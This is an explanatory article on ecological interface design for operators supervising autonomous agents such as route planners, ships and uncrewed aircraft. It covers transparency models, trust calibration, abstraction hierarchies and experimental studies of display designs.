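# Ecological interface design for showing an autonomous agent's state and uncertainty to operators

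## What an operator must know about an autonomous agent

Ecological interface design is a method for designing the displays people use to supervise complex systems. These displays show the system's limits and possibilities, so that operators can see what is going wrong and what could happen next without working it out in their heads. Designers first used the method mainly for physical plants such as nuclear power stations. They have since applied it to uncrewed vehicles and ships, where much of what operators need to see is the behaviour of an autonomous agent. An autonomous agent is software that plans or acts for itself within a task, such as a route planner or a ship's collision-avoidance system.

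Suppose a naval operator has three uncrewed aircraft on a map when a new target appears, and the planner assigns the one farthest away. *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems* (Kilgore and Voshell, 2014) describes a case like this. The choice may be a good one, because the distant aircraft may be fast enough to arrive first or may carry the only suitable sensor. But it looks like a mistake on the map, which shows the aircraft, the target and the new route but not speed or sensor fit. Standard military symbols show little beyond a vehicle's location and broad type. To check the assignment, the operator has to click on each aircraft, read its speed and sensors in a pop-up window, and remember them while opening the next one. An operator short of time will probably skip the check and either accept the plan unexamined or send the nearest aircraft instead.

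### From steering to supervising

The operator's work in this example, which involves no flying, is usually called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines this as one or more people setting the starting conditions for a computer, monitoring it, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. Closing the loop means measuring the result of one action and using it to correct the next, as an autopilot does when it compares a ship's heading with the ordered course and moves the rudder.

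Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. With the three aircraft, planning is deciding what the mission should achieve, and programming is entering goals and limits in a form the software can use. Monitoring is watching the assignments and the flights. The operator needs to diagnose the odd choice of aircraft before sensibly deciding whether to intervene. Learning from the episode will affect how closely the operator checks the next plan.

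Automating uncrewed vehicles changes the operator's work more than it reduces it. Operators used to watch a video feed and steer with continuous commands. As Kilgore and Voshell explain, onboard systems now do much of the steering, navigation and hazard detection, which lets one person or a small team manage several vehicles. Operators instead monitor the system, work out what it is doing, coordinate vehicles, and change plans when the mission or the weather changes. They also lose the good deal they used to learn about a vehicle's condition by steering it, and must rely on what the display shows and what they can infer from it.

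Merchant shipping has begun to make the same change. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), which contains the code, defines a MASS as a ship that can operate, to varying degrees, independently of human interaction. A remote operation centre is a site away from the ship, usually ashore, where people supervise or control some or all of its functions. Few ships yet sail without a crew or under remote control, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The code is voluntary for now and covers cargo ships, not naval vehicles.

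Under the code, people in such a centre should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) lists four tasks for a remote operator: monitoring, supervision, intervention and direct control. Some operators stay on standby until the system requests help. They come to the problem late, perhaps when another ship is already close, and must work out the situation almost entirely from the screen.

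### Four kinds of information

A display for this work may have to convey four different things, and they are easy to run together.

Agent state is what the agent is doing, intends to do and can do now, including its health, mode and resources. Kilgore and Voshell discuss uncrewed aircraft that behave differently after losing their radio link. Some can continue along a filed course for a time, others hold their present heading and altitude indefinitely, and others abandon the flight plan after a short period and go to an emergency landing site. If an indicator only changes from "active" to "lost", the operator has to remember which of these behaviours applies to this aircraft. For ships, the state also includes who is in charge. IMO asks that remote operators know the condition of the link, which systems they can control, and where the ship is currently being controlled from.

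The agent's reasons are the rules, goals and limits that led to an action. Suppose an operator ashore sees an autonomous ship turn to starboard (right) in response to another vessel on that side. If the two vessels are crossing, the turn fits the international collision regulations, which require the ship with the other to starboard to keep out of the way. If the other vessel is overtaking, it must keep clear, and the autonomous ship should normally hold its course and speed. Near the boundary between crossing and overtaking, the radar picture looks much the same in both cases, so the operator cannot judge the turn without knowing which rule the system applied.

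Reasons can also be goals that nobody stated for the mission. *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning* (Linegang, Stoner and colleagues, 2006) describes a US Navy programme in which expert operators sometimes questioned the software's plans and had difficulty understanding how and why it produced them. The paper attributes this partly to mismatched goals. The commander and the software share the explicit goals, such as identifying threats in a region. But the commander may also have implicit goals that never reach the software, such as staying unnoticed by the enemy, while the software has pre-programmed goals such as saving fuel. A plan that is excellent by the software's criteria can therefore be poor by the commander's. Showing the route in more detail would not settle this disagreement about goals.

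Environmental uncertainty is doubt about the facts the agent works from. An unidentified radar contact may be a fishing boat, a yacht or an echo from the waves. The wind along a route may differ from the forecast, and a headwind can delay a vehicle enough to spoil a plan that was sound when the operator approved it. This uncertainty comes from the data, so it would remain if a person took over the planning.

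Agent confidence is the agent's estimate of the chance that its output is right. For example, a camera system may classify a contact as a sailing vessel with 70% confidence. If its estimates are accurate, about 70 of every 100 classifications made with 70% confidence will be correct. But the estimates may be inaccurate, and software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

An agent's confidence often falls as environmental uncertainty rises, but not always. A planner that treats the forecast wind as exact may give near-certainty for an arrival time that is very doubtful. A classifier may give low confidence for a contact in plain view in clear daylight because its training data contained few vessels of that type. A single warning colour for "uncertain" would not distinguish environmental uncertainty from low confidence, which call for different responses. Doubt about a contact is a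 reason to seek another sensor reading or leave more room, whereas low confidence on a clear picture is a reason for the operator to look at the picture and decide.

Such displays aim for agent transparency, which is the extent to which they let the operator understand the agent's intentions, reasons and expected results. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) arranges this information in levels, and many later experiments use its model.

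### Situation awareness and workload

All this information is meant to improve the operator's situation awareness, which has three parts: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. Chen and colleagues take the concept from the engineer Mica Endsley, and the definition in the IMO code has the same three parts. For example, an operator may notice that an aircraft has lost its link, understand that it will now leave its search area, and foresee that the search will finish late. Researchers commonly measure situation awareness with probe questions. They pause or interrupt a simulation, ask something such as which vehicle will reach its target first, and compare the answer with the simulation's true state.

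Workload is the demand a task makes on a person's limited capacity for attention and thought. The most common measure is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance.

More information can raise or lower an operator's workload. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise as a display gives the operator more to read and process, but they also point out that software can take over calculations the operator would otherwise have to do. For the three aircraft, showing each one's arrival time adds an item to the screen but removes the need to work out distance and speed. An operator who has stopped checking the agent may also find the job very easy, so low workload does not prove that a display is good.

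### Accepting and refusing advice

An operator who supervises an agent must repeatedly decide whether to accept or change its plan. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation misuse, which can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. For example, an operator misuses a planner by accepting, without checking, a plan that sends the wrong aircraft. The opposite fault is disuse, which *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes as under-use of automated aids. Overruling the planner's correct choice because the aircraft looks too far away is an example of disuse.

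Chen and colleagues connect these faults to signal detection theory, a method for scoring yes-or-no judgements. The judgement here is whether the agent's advice is right, and it has four possible outcomes.

| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator refuses the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Hit (proper use) | Miss (disuse) |
| Advice is wrong | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection (proper refusal) |

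In this table, a "false alarm" is the operator's mistake of accepting bad advice, not an alarm that the agent raised without cause. Chen and colleagues also list a fifth outcome, in which the operator rightly distrusts the advice but replaces it with something that is also wrong. This can happen when a display helps the operator notice a bad plan but not find a better one. With the three aircraft, the operator would overrule a bad assignment and then choose another unsuitable aircraft.

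Two rates are needed to describe an operator's performance. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator refuses. If an agent gives advice 100 times and is right 80 times, an operator who accepts everything makes 80 good decisions, with a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of zero. An operator who refuses all 20 wrong recommendations and 20 of the right ones also makes 80 good decisions, but with a hit rate of 75% and a correct rejection rate of 100%. The two operators make opposite errors, which are unlikely to be equally serious at sea. Refusing a good route may waste fuel, while accepting a bad manoeuvre may cause a collision.

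Trust calibration is the match between how far an operator relies on an agent and how reliable the agent is. Better calibration can mean less trust. If a display reveals that a planner is using old weather data, the operator should rely on it less, and Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. Reliance also has to match reliability case by case. An operator who accepts 80% of the advice from an agent that is right 80% of the time may look well calibrated but still accept bad advice and reject good advice.

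An operator may rely on an agent's silence as well as its recommendations, taking the absence of a collision warning as a sign that no ship is near. The table does not cover this case directly, because there is no advice to accept or refuse. Reliance on silence matters a good deal in a remote operation centre, where people may spend long periods waiting for an alert.

### The cost of another fact on the screen

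Trying to fix the puzzling map by showing everything would give an operator with three aircraft 24 more items to read, before any other traffic or alerts appear. Each aircraft would add eight: speed, sensors, fuel, link, mode, the planner's goals, the uncertainty in the weather forecast and the agent's confidence.

Whether the operator notices the item that matters depends partly on its salience, meaning how strongly it draws the eye compared with its surroundings. Differences in colour, size or number can stand out before a person has deliberately looked at any single item. A red symbol is conspicuous among grey ones but not among twenty other red ones. The IMO code addresses a similar problem with alerts by calling for no more than one alert per situation where practicable, as few high-priority alerts as possible, and a way to judge which alert is more urgent.

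Making uncertain items less salient can also hide urgent ones. If a designer draws doubtful radar contacts faintly to show how little the system knows about them, an unidentified contact close ahead would be among the hardest to see, even though it may be the most urgent thing on the chart.

Each added fact helps the operator's judgement only if the operator can read it in time and it does not hide something more urgent. Besides checking whether operators understand a new symbol, a test of a display must therefore measure whether they accept more correct advice and reject more incorrect advice, how long they take, and what they miss elsewhere on the screen while reading.

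## How ecological interface design decides what to display

Ecological interface design gives designers a way to choose what to display when they cannot fit every fact on the screen. It starts from the system and the limits on what it can do, whereas a common alternative is to list the emergencies that might occur and work out what an operator would need to know in each. Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente set out ecological interface design between 1989 and 1992, building on research at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. The method prescribes no particular style of graphics. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), by one of the method's later developers, describes it as a process for exploring work domains, meaning the systems and surroundings that people are trying to control.

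### Faults that nobody foresaw

The method grew out of a review by researchers at Risø of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) recount in *Ecological Interface Design* that the errors that caused accidents arose when operators met unfamiliar situations that designers had not foreseen, or could not have. Operators cannot rely on a display based on a list of foreseen emergencies in such situations.

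Although designers cannot list every fault, they can list the constraints on a system, which are the relationships that hold while it works normally. For example, the water level in a tank rises when more water flows in than out. If the meters show more water entering than leaving but the level falls, something is wrong, even if neither the operator nor the designer has ever met this fault. In a leak, mass is still conserved, but the readings do not balance because water is leaving by a route that no meter covers.

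To catch such a fault, the operator needs to see every variable in the relationship. An operator who can see the inflow and the level but not the outflow cannot tell a leak from heavy demand.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators judged how much cooling water the reactor circuit held from the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This rule worked in normal conditions but failed once the coolant reached boiling point and steam formed in the circuit. The operators kept using it. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the display should have let them see directly that the coolant had reached boiling conditions, so they could tell that the pressurizer level no longer indicated how much water was in the circuit.

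### Why seeing takes less effort than working out

The word "ecological" comes from the psychology of James Gibson, who studied how people and animals perceive their natural surroundings. Gibson used the word "affordance" for a possibility for action that the surroundings offer. For example, a surface at knee height affords sitting, and a person can see this without measuring or calculating anything.

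Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, compare two instruments to explain how ecological displays save effort. Measuring the area of an irregular shape with a ruler takes many readings and knowledge of how to combine them. A polar planimeter gives the area directly, although it is useless for most other jobs. Conventional control rooms resemble the ruler because they have one indicator for each sensor and the operator must combine the readings. They also imagine someone tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms while reading 15 dials that give the positions of the arms, the laces and the shoe. This everyday task becomes very hard even though the dials show every position.

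Combining readings is slow because people reason one step at a time and can hold only a few facts in mind, but they can perceive many features of a scene at once. The 1992 paper cites an experiment in which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but their answers varied more than ten times as widely and sometimes included extreme errors. Judgements by eye were rarely exact but always close. For an operator supervising a ship, one extreme error may matter more than many small ones.

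This advantage depends on practice and on the display being complete. In one set of studies that Vicente and Rasmussen review, people estimated the causes of a failure from a diagram with some branches missing. Both technical experts and novices tended to overlook the omitted causes. In a later study of management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram. A display that omits some of the limits on a ship's route could mislead an operator in the same way.

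### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen distinguished three ways in which people control what they do, and ecological interface design has a principle for each.

Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs little conscious thought, such as dragging a route line clear of a shoal. The operator responds to continuous signals in space and time. To support this behaviour, ecological interface design lets operators act directly on the objects in the display and groups small visual elements into larger ones, as practised movements combine into larger movements. Experienced musicians, for example, read and play groups of notes as single units.

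Rule-based behaviour is a stored response to a familiar sign, such as asking for a new route when a symbol turns red. It fails when the sign appears but the underlying condition has changed, as at Three Mile Island. Designers should therefore match each constraint in the work domain consistently to one cue on the display, so that the cue changes whenever the condition does.

In knowledge-based behaviour, people reason from an understanding of how the system works. This is slow and prone to error, but it is the only one of the three kinds of behaviour that can deal with a new situation. To support it, ecological interface design displays a model of the work domain, in the form of an abstraction hierarchy, so that operators do not have to keep the model in memory.

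The display should never force an operator to think harder than the task requires, but it has to support all three kinds of behaviour because real tasks mix them. It also has to allow for mistakes. In *Coping with human errors through system design*, Rasmussen and Vicente attribute many errors to how people learn and adapt. They argue that neither training nor a perfect display can remove these errors, and they recommend designs that help people recover from them.

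### An abstraction hierarchy for a survey vessel

An abstraction hierarchy describes a work domain at several levels, usually five, from its purposes down to its physical parts. Means-ends links connect each item to the reasons for it at the level above and the ways of achieving it at the level below. In an invented example, an uncrewed vessel maps the seabed near a busy port with sonar while an operator supervises it from shore.

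The top level, functional purpose, covers what the vessel is for. The vessel must finish the map by a deadline, stay clear of ships and shoals, and return with energy in reserve.

Abstract function, the next level, contains the laws and balances that determine whether the vessel can meet those purposes. The time needed must not exceed the time left, and the battery must hold enough energy for the remaining work and the trip home. The vessel must also be able to stop within the distance at which it detects an obstacle.

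Generalised function covers the processes that maintain these balances: moving, detecting obstacles, measuring depth, fixing position and communicating with the shore. The next level down, physical function, lists the equipment that carries out these processes and what each item can do now. For example, the radar and camera detect obstacles, and the motor and battery move the vessel. The bottom level, physical form, gives the location, shape and condition of things, such as the vessel's draught (how deep its hull reaches), the positions of other ships and the area of rain on the chart.

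A designer can now trace the links from components to purposes. The radar detects obstacles, which keeps the stopping distance within safe limits to avoid collisions. The motor is linked to all three purposes, because speed affects the deadline, the energy reserve and the stopping distance. An operator who changes the speed for one purpose therefore needs to see the effect on the other two. Each level contributes variables to the display, most of them with some uncertainty.

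| Level | Variables to display | Where uncertainty enters |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Area mapped, deadline, required clearance, required energy reserve | How far one purpose may give way to another |
| Abstract function | Time left and time needed; energy left and energy needed; detection distance and stopping distance | Wind and current along the rest of the route |
| Generalised function | Speed, power use, detection distance, width of seabed mapped on each pass, link quality | Detection distance in rain |
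| Physical function | Setting, condition and present limits of each device | Battery ageing, radar performance |
| Physical form | Positions of the vessel, ships, shoals and rain; draught | Unidentified contacts, old chart data |

Uncertainty about one item, such as radar range in rain, can affect the whole mission. Suppose the vessel needs 20 seconds to confirm an obstacle and start braking, and then slows by 0.05 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs 20v + v²/(2 × 0.05) metres to stop. At its planned speed of 6 knots, or 3.1 metres per second, that is about 157 metres. In clear weather the radar detects a small drifting boat at 600 metres, so the vessel could safely travel at up to 13 knots. In heavy rain the range falls to between 100 and 200 metres, which lowers the highest safe speed to between 4.5 and 7 knots, so the planned 6 knots may be unsafe.

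Slowing down could make the survey late. If 60 nautical miles of survey lines remain and the deadline is 12 hours away, the vessel must average at least 5 knots. At 4.5 knots it would need more than 13 hours. A conventional display might show rain intensity, speed and remaining distance in three places. A designer using the hierarchy might instead choose a single speed scale that marks the planned 6 knots, the 5 knots needed for the deadline and the uncertain safety limit between 4.5 and 7. The operator could then see that 5 knots would keep the survey on time and leave more room to stop than 6 knots would, but would still be too fast if the radar range is at its worst.

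Vicente and Rasmussen describe faults spreading upwards through a hierarchy, from a leaking tank to the balance of water and then to the purpose of the plant. Uncertainty spreads upwards in the same way, so a designer who shows it only beside the radar reading leaves the operator to work out how it affects the speed and the deadline.

Linegang and colleagues built such a hierarchy for naval reconnaissance by uncrewed vehicles. The mission had three purposes, which were to gather intelligence, remain secret and preserve the vehicles. In their proposed display, a red boundary on the map combined everything that could destroy or strand a vehicle, including weather, limited range and enemy weapons. A blue boundary marked where the enemy might detect it. An operator could split the red boundary into its parts to see whether a route avoided a storm or a missile battery. Kilgore and Voshell later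 used the ecological approach in their displays for naval uncrewed vehicles.

### Evidence from process control

Vicente and Rasmussen tested the theory on DURESS, the Dual Reservoir System Simulation. It is a microworld, a simulation small enough for a laboratory but with some of the delays and interactions of a real plant. Two supply lines feed two tanks. The operator controls six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one tank at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C and supply enough water from each.

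The ecological display draws the governing equations as shapes. The volume of water in a tank changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the density of water. A bar at the top of the tank shows the inflow, a bar at the bottom shows the outflow, and a line joins their ends. If the two flows are equal, the line is vertical. If the outflow is greater, the bottom bar is longer and the line slants outward toward it, so the operator can see that the tank is emptying and how fast. A blocked valve is also easy to spot, because the display shows the valve set to open but no flow through it.

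The 1992 paper summarises the first experiment, in which participants used two displays. One showed only component settings and the variables the operator had to keep on target. The other added the flows and balances from the higher levels of the hierarchy. Participants watched DURESS for 25 to 30 seconds while it ran normally, developed a fault or behaved in a physically impossible way. They then diagnosed its state and recalled the values of its variables. They had no feedback, no training in diagnosis and only one session to get used to each display.

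Participants diagnosed the system better with the fuller display, but the benefit was mainly for those with theoretical knowledge of such processes. Accurate diagnosis correlated with good memory for the flows and balances, but had no significant correlation with memory for component settings. Because the fuller display contained more information, the experiment supports the choice of what to show more than the choice of shapes used to show it. Participants watched the system but did not control it.

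Greg Jamieson's 2007 study applied ecological interface design to a petrochemical process, using a display that grouped information about equipment, functions and tasks. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) reports that operators using this display had higher performance scores and diagnosed faults better than those using the existing process display.

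Some evidence for ecological interface design comes from outside industrial plants. *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control* describes an experiment in which experienced army officers worked through simulated tactical operations. The ecological display produced significantly better results than a version of an existing display on six of seven measures.

The process-control studies concern physical plants whose governing equations engineers know, not agents that learn. Vicente and Rasmussen state that the method can succeed only as far as designers understand the system. A water tank obeys the conservation of mass whatever goes wrong with it, but no comparable law connects a camera image to the label that a neural network gives it, so a designer cannot display a balance that visibly breaks when the network makes a mistake. The studies are therefore better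 evidence for displaying an agent's surroundings, such as the depth of water or the energy in a battery, than for displaying how a learned system reaches its decisions.

### What happens when the sensors are wrong

An ecological display turns measurements into a clear shape, which could make bad measurements look convincing. Vicente and Rasmussen raised this problem themselves. Sensors are noisy and the designer's equations are never exact, so the figures will not balance perfectly even in a healthy system. Some higher-level variables have no sensor, so software has to calculate them. The operator also has to "trust the designer", in the words of the 1990 paper, because the display shows only the properties the designer chose to include.

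St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) tested this concern directly in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise* by gradually increasing the noise in some of the sensors of DURESS III, a later version of the simulation. At every noise level, participants with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than those with a different display.

The number of sensors also matters. *Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) summarises a study in which Reising and Sanderson compared ecological and conventional displays of a process with either the minimum adequate set of sensors or a much fuller one. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the fuller set. The paper also describes a study in which Catherine Burns varied how closely a display integrated related information. People detected faults fastest with loose integration,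 but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the closest integration.

These results answer the objection where the system has enough independent measurements, because a faulty sensor then upsets a balance just as a leak does. With too few measurements, nothing may contradict a wrong reading. If software estimates the survey vessel's radar range from a rain forecast, a poor forecast will produce a wrong speed limit that looks just like a correct one. The operator could check the estimate against a known object. If the chart places a buoy 150 metres away and the radar does not detect it, the operator has good reason to think that an assumed range of 200 metres is too long.

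### Where the agent belongs

The survey vessel's hierarchy contains a radar, a battery and other ships, but no route planner. Vicente and Rasmussen deliberately leave out controlling agents because the hierarchy is meant to describe what the system can do, and different people or programs may use those possibilities in different ways. The hierarchy therefore remains valid when an operator takes over from the software or an engineer replaces one planner with another.

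However, an operator trying to understand a planner may need the omitted information. Linegang and colleagues worked with software whose built-in goals differed from the commander's unstated ones. They argue that a display based on what human experts consider relevant will tend to hide factors that only the software uses. They propose analysing the whole mission environment and displaying everything that could affect a plan, including factors that experts normally ignore.

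An ecological display would show the operator the storm or range limit that a route avoids, but not how heavily the planner weighs each. Given the same deadline and battery limit, one planner might choose a route that finishes early with little energy in reserve, while another might not. The difference comes from the planners' settings, which no model of the sea and the vessel includes.

The 1992 paper suggests filling the gap by adding other constraints, such as possible strategies, safety boundaries and operating rules, as further visual layers. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, 2014) urges designers to look past the "ecological" label and focus on whether a display supports productive thinking. By that standard, an operator who has to judge a plan needs to see the agent's goals as well as the work domain.

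If the display calculates the speed limit from independent measurements and shows the speed the planner has chosen in a separate layer on top, the operator can see when the two disagree. Calculating the limit from the planner's own estimate of radar range would make a wrong estimate look like a fact about the world.

### Air traffic displays and planners that share their limits

The solution space diagram is a well-developed example of this arrangement from air traffic control. It shows which headings and speeds are safe for a selected aircraft, and an agent's advice is one of them. An arrow shows the aircraft's current heading and speed, within a ring bounded by its minimum and maximum speeds. Each nearby aircraft adds a triangular conflict zone.

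To draw a zone, the software finds every velocity of the selected aircraft, relative to one other aircraft, that would bring the two within 5 nautical miles of each other, the minimum horizontal separation. These velocities form a cone. Shifting the cone by the other aircraft's velocity gives the headings and speeds that the selected aircraft must avoid. If the tip of the arrow lies inside a zone, the aircraft are on course to come too close, and the controller can solve the problem by moving the tip outside all the zones. Ship collision displays have since used similar geometry.

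Borst and colleagues tested how well people could judge automated advice with this diagram when some of its data were wrong. Sixteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology, none of them professional controllers, monitored simulated traffic while software recommended manoeuvres for particular aircraft. The software would carry out any recommendation that a participant did not accept or reject within 30 seconds.

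In half of the measured runs, one aircraft reported a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position. This shifted its conflict zone and could open a gap that only looked safe. Three of the four recommendations in those runs were wrong. Every participant had the solution space diagram, so the experiment did not compare it with a conventional display. Half of them could also click on a conflict zone to highlight the aircraft responsible, or point at an aircraft to highlight its zone.

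In complex traffic, participants with the extra aid were significantly more likely to identify the faulty aircraft and explain the error, but they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. This was largely because the simulator allowed manual control of an aircraft only after the software had given advice about it. Ten of the sixteen participants used the accept and reject buttons mainly to gain control and then directed the aircraft as they preferred, so accepting advice often did not mean agreeing with it. Participants gave 349 manual commands in all, when 256 would have been enough.

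According to Borst and colleagues, a display that shows every safe option helps a controller judge the agent's recommendation but also makes it easier to prefer something else. This makes it harder to score advice as right or wrong. When several manoeuvres are safe, a controller who replaces a good recommendation with another good option loses little, but the choice would still be scored as a miss.

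In 2024 the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre put into operation a conflict-resolution display that builds on the solution space diagram. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes a planner built on the same kind of geometry. From an aircraft's position, the algorithm works out which points on a grid it can reach without a conflict, given its turning limits and the planned routes of other aircraft. It then uses A*, a standard search method, to build a route from point to point to the aircraft's exit from the sector.

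In a Dutch sector, with grid points 2.5 nautical miles apart, the fastest version found a route in 3.20 milliseconds on average. That is fast enough for a controller to try alternatives and see the results at once. Another version was about 27 times slower, but it searches more possibilities and can find safe routes that the fastest one misses.

The planner works with limits that a display can also draw, so a controller could see which aircraft blocks the direct route. An operator would also need to see the planner's objective, because that determines which safe route it prefers, and the limits do not show it. The objective is normally to minimise delay, although Zou and colleagues also tested an extension that takes account of extra separation. The researchers distinguish between a planner whose steps people can inspect and one that people understand. They measured the planner's speed and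 its success in finding routes, but ran no study with controllers.

### Complexity and training

Borst and colleagues state that ecological displays are not intuitive by default and always require some training. The solution space diagram, for example, is full of overlapping triangles and is not easy to read at first sight. All their participants already knew how the diagram worked, but only three of the eight with the extra aid discovered the most efficient way to use it, which was to click first on the conflict zones near the recommended manoeuvre. Two of those three rejected most of the wrong advice.

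When Linegang and colleagues showed their naval displays to experts, those who knew the planning software were generally positive, though they found problems with the interface. Those who knew it less well also objected to some of the underlying ideas, such as grouping together information that naval displays traditionally keep apart. The researchers expected harsher criticism of features that reflect the software's built-in goals, and were reluctant to remove them for that reason alone. That may be sensible, but it also makes it harder to treat users' criticism as evidence against the design.

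Vicente and Rasmussen answer the complaint about complexity by arguing that much of it comes from the work itself. A complicated system needs complicated control, so if the display omits the complications, the designer, the machine or the operator must handle them elsewhere. This argument does not justify every crowded screen. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed applications of the method since 1992 and found that designers had used it in varying ways, so a display called "ecological" does not necessarily follow all three principles.

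The answer also depends on who uses the display. Vicente and Rasmussen had in mind experienced operators who were rigorously trained and used the same interface every day. An operator on standby in a remote operation centre, there to help when a ship requests it, may rarely practise with the display and would need regular exercises on simulated faults to read it quickly when a real one occurs.

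## A design case: displays for teams of naval uncrewed vehicles

Kilgore and Voshell applied ecological interface design to teams of uncrewed aircraft and watercraft that differ in speed, fuel, sensors and behaviour. Both researchers worked at Charles River Analytics, a US technology company, and two Navy bodies funded the work. Springer published their paper in the proceedings of a 2014 conference on human-computer interaction. *Advanced Mission Display and Planning Tools (AMPT)* (2012), an abstract from the Navy's small-business research programme (SBIR), describes one of the projects behind the paper. It proposed developing the displays together with a planner that would handle hard and soft constraints.

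The designers first built several abstraction hierarchies of naval missions, drawing on experts, simulations and earlier studies of operators' work. Their scenarios put many military and civilian vehicles in a confined space, mixed crewed with uncrewed traffic, and included intermittent radio links. They looked for differences between vehicles that affect the mission but that planning software usually does not show. For example, a vehicle that cannot sense and avoid other traffic by itself must stay farther from it, which limits where the planner can send it.

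The designers used these models to work out which judgements operators have to make and what information they need. They then built prototypes and sought feedback from experts and potential users. The paper includes none of the hierarchies, so readers cannot trace a graphic to the constraint behind it or check whether the designers overlooked any constraints.

### Arrival time as size, sensor fit as opacity

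When a planner sends the farthest of three aircraft to a new target, an operator cannot tell why from the map alone. Kilgore and Voshell propose larger icons for vehicles that can reach the target sooner and more opaque icons for vehicles whose sensors better suit the task. Opacity ranges from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). A rule that ties a variable to a visual property is called an encoding, and this design uses two on each icon.

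The paper gives no formulas, so the rules and numbers in this example are invented. The task is to identify a small boat on a clear night. Aircraft A has a daylight camera, B has an imaging radar and C has an infrared camera. Sensor fit runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal). Each aircraft's icon is 48 pixels wide, minus 2 pixels for every minute until it arrives, with a minimum width of 16 pixels. The icon's opacity is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the sensor fit, so even an aircraft with a useless sensor remains faintly visible.

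| Aircraft | Distance (nautical miles) | Speed (knots) | Arrival time (minutes) | Sensor fit | Icon width (pixels) | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 12 | 0.1 | 24 | 0.28 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 10 | 0.5 | 28 | 0.60 |
| C | 16 | 240 | 4 | 0.9 | 40 | 0.92 |

The operator sees that the icon for C, the farthest aircraft, is the largest and almost solid, while the icon for A, the nearest, is small and faint. The planner's choice of C now looks sensible, and the operator can compare all three aircraft without opening a window for each.

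Chen and colleagues describe a version that sizes each icon relative to the others. The vehicle that would arrive first then always has the largest icon, even if it needs an hour to arrive. The fixed rule in the example avoids this, but it draws every vehicle more than 16 minutes away at the same size. Both versions also have a problem when two targets appear at once, because a vehicle may be close to one target and far from the other, but its icon can have only one size.

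Chen and colleagues' model of agent transparency puts an agent's plans and state at level 1, its reasons at level 2 and its projected outcomes at level 3. They class these icons as level 2. However, the icons show the planner's reasons only if it based its choice on arrival time and sensor fit. If the planner chose C because B was short of fuel, the icons would suggest a plausible but wrong explanation.

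### When size and opacity conflict

Now suppose thick cloud moves over the boat and the task changes to tracking the boat. C's infrared camera works poorly through cloud, so its sensor fit drops to 0.4 and its opacity to 0.52. B's radar is well suited to the new task, so its fit rises to 0.95 and its opacity to 0.96. The arrival times stay the same. The operator sees a large, half-faded icon for C and a smaller, solid one for B.

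The right choice depends on how long the boat will be there, which neither size nor opacity shows. If the boat will reach harbour in eight minutes, only C can arrive in time, and a poor view is better than none. If it will stay for an hour, B's later arrival hardly matters.

An operator in a hurry might choose the icon that stands out more, which can depend on a minor choice of graphics. An icon's area multiplied by its opacity roughly measures how much colour it puts on the screen. By this measure, C has about 11% more colour than B under the rule above. If the designer had made the icon's area shrink steadily with arrival time instead of its width, B would have about 29% more than C in the same mission.

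Combining arrival time and sensor fit into one score would hide the trade-off between them. It might be better to show the deadline as well, perhaps by crossing out vehicles that would arrive too late, and let the operator compare the rest.

### A faint icon does not mean an uncertain one

Opacity in this design shows capability, not uncertainty. Aircraft A is faint because its daylight camera is useless at night. Its position may still be accurate to a few metres, and the software may assign high confidence to its assessment of the camera.

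Later designs changed the meaning of opacity. IMPACT, a US military project on supervising mixed teams of uncrewed vehicles, used it to show uncertainty, so an operator who had learned that convention might think A's position was uncertain and waste time checking it.

Kilgore and Voshell count uncertainty among the abstract properties that a display can make visible, along with the source and age of information. They have also experimented with colour, blur and animation. Sensor fit may be uncertain, for example if the forecast leaves it unclear whether cloud will cover the target. A designer who has used opacity for sensor fit needs another visual property to show that uncertainty.

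A faint icon could also hide something urgent, such as an engine fault on A, so fault warnings should stay solid.

### After a vehicle loses its link

A typical display marks the place, and perhaps the time, at which a vehicle lost its radio link. Kilgore and Voshell's version adds the route the vehicle should now be following under its preloaded instructions. In their example, an aircraft flies straight to an emergency landing site, and the display estimates how far it has travelled since the link failed. The display also shows that, if the link returns, the aircraft will turn at once towards its next waypoint, or planned point on its route. The operator can keep other vehicles clear of both paths and should not be surprised by the sudden turn.

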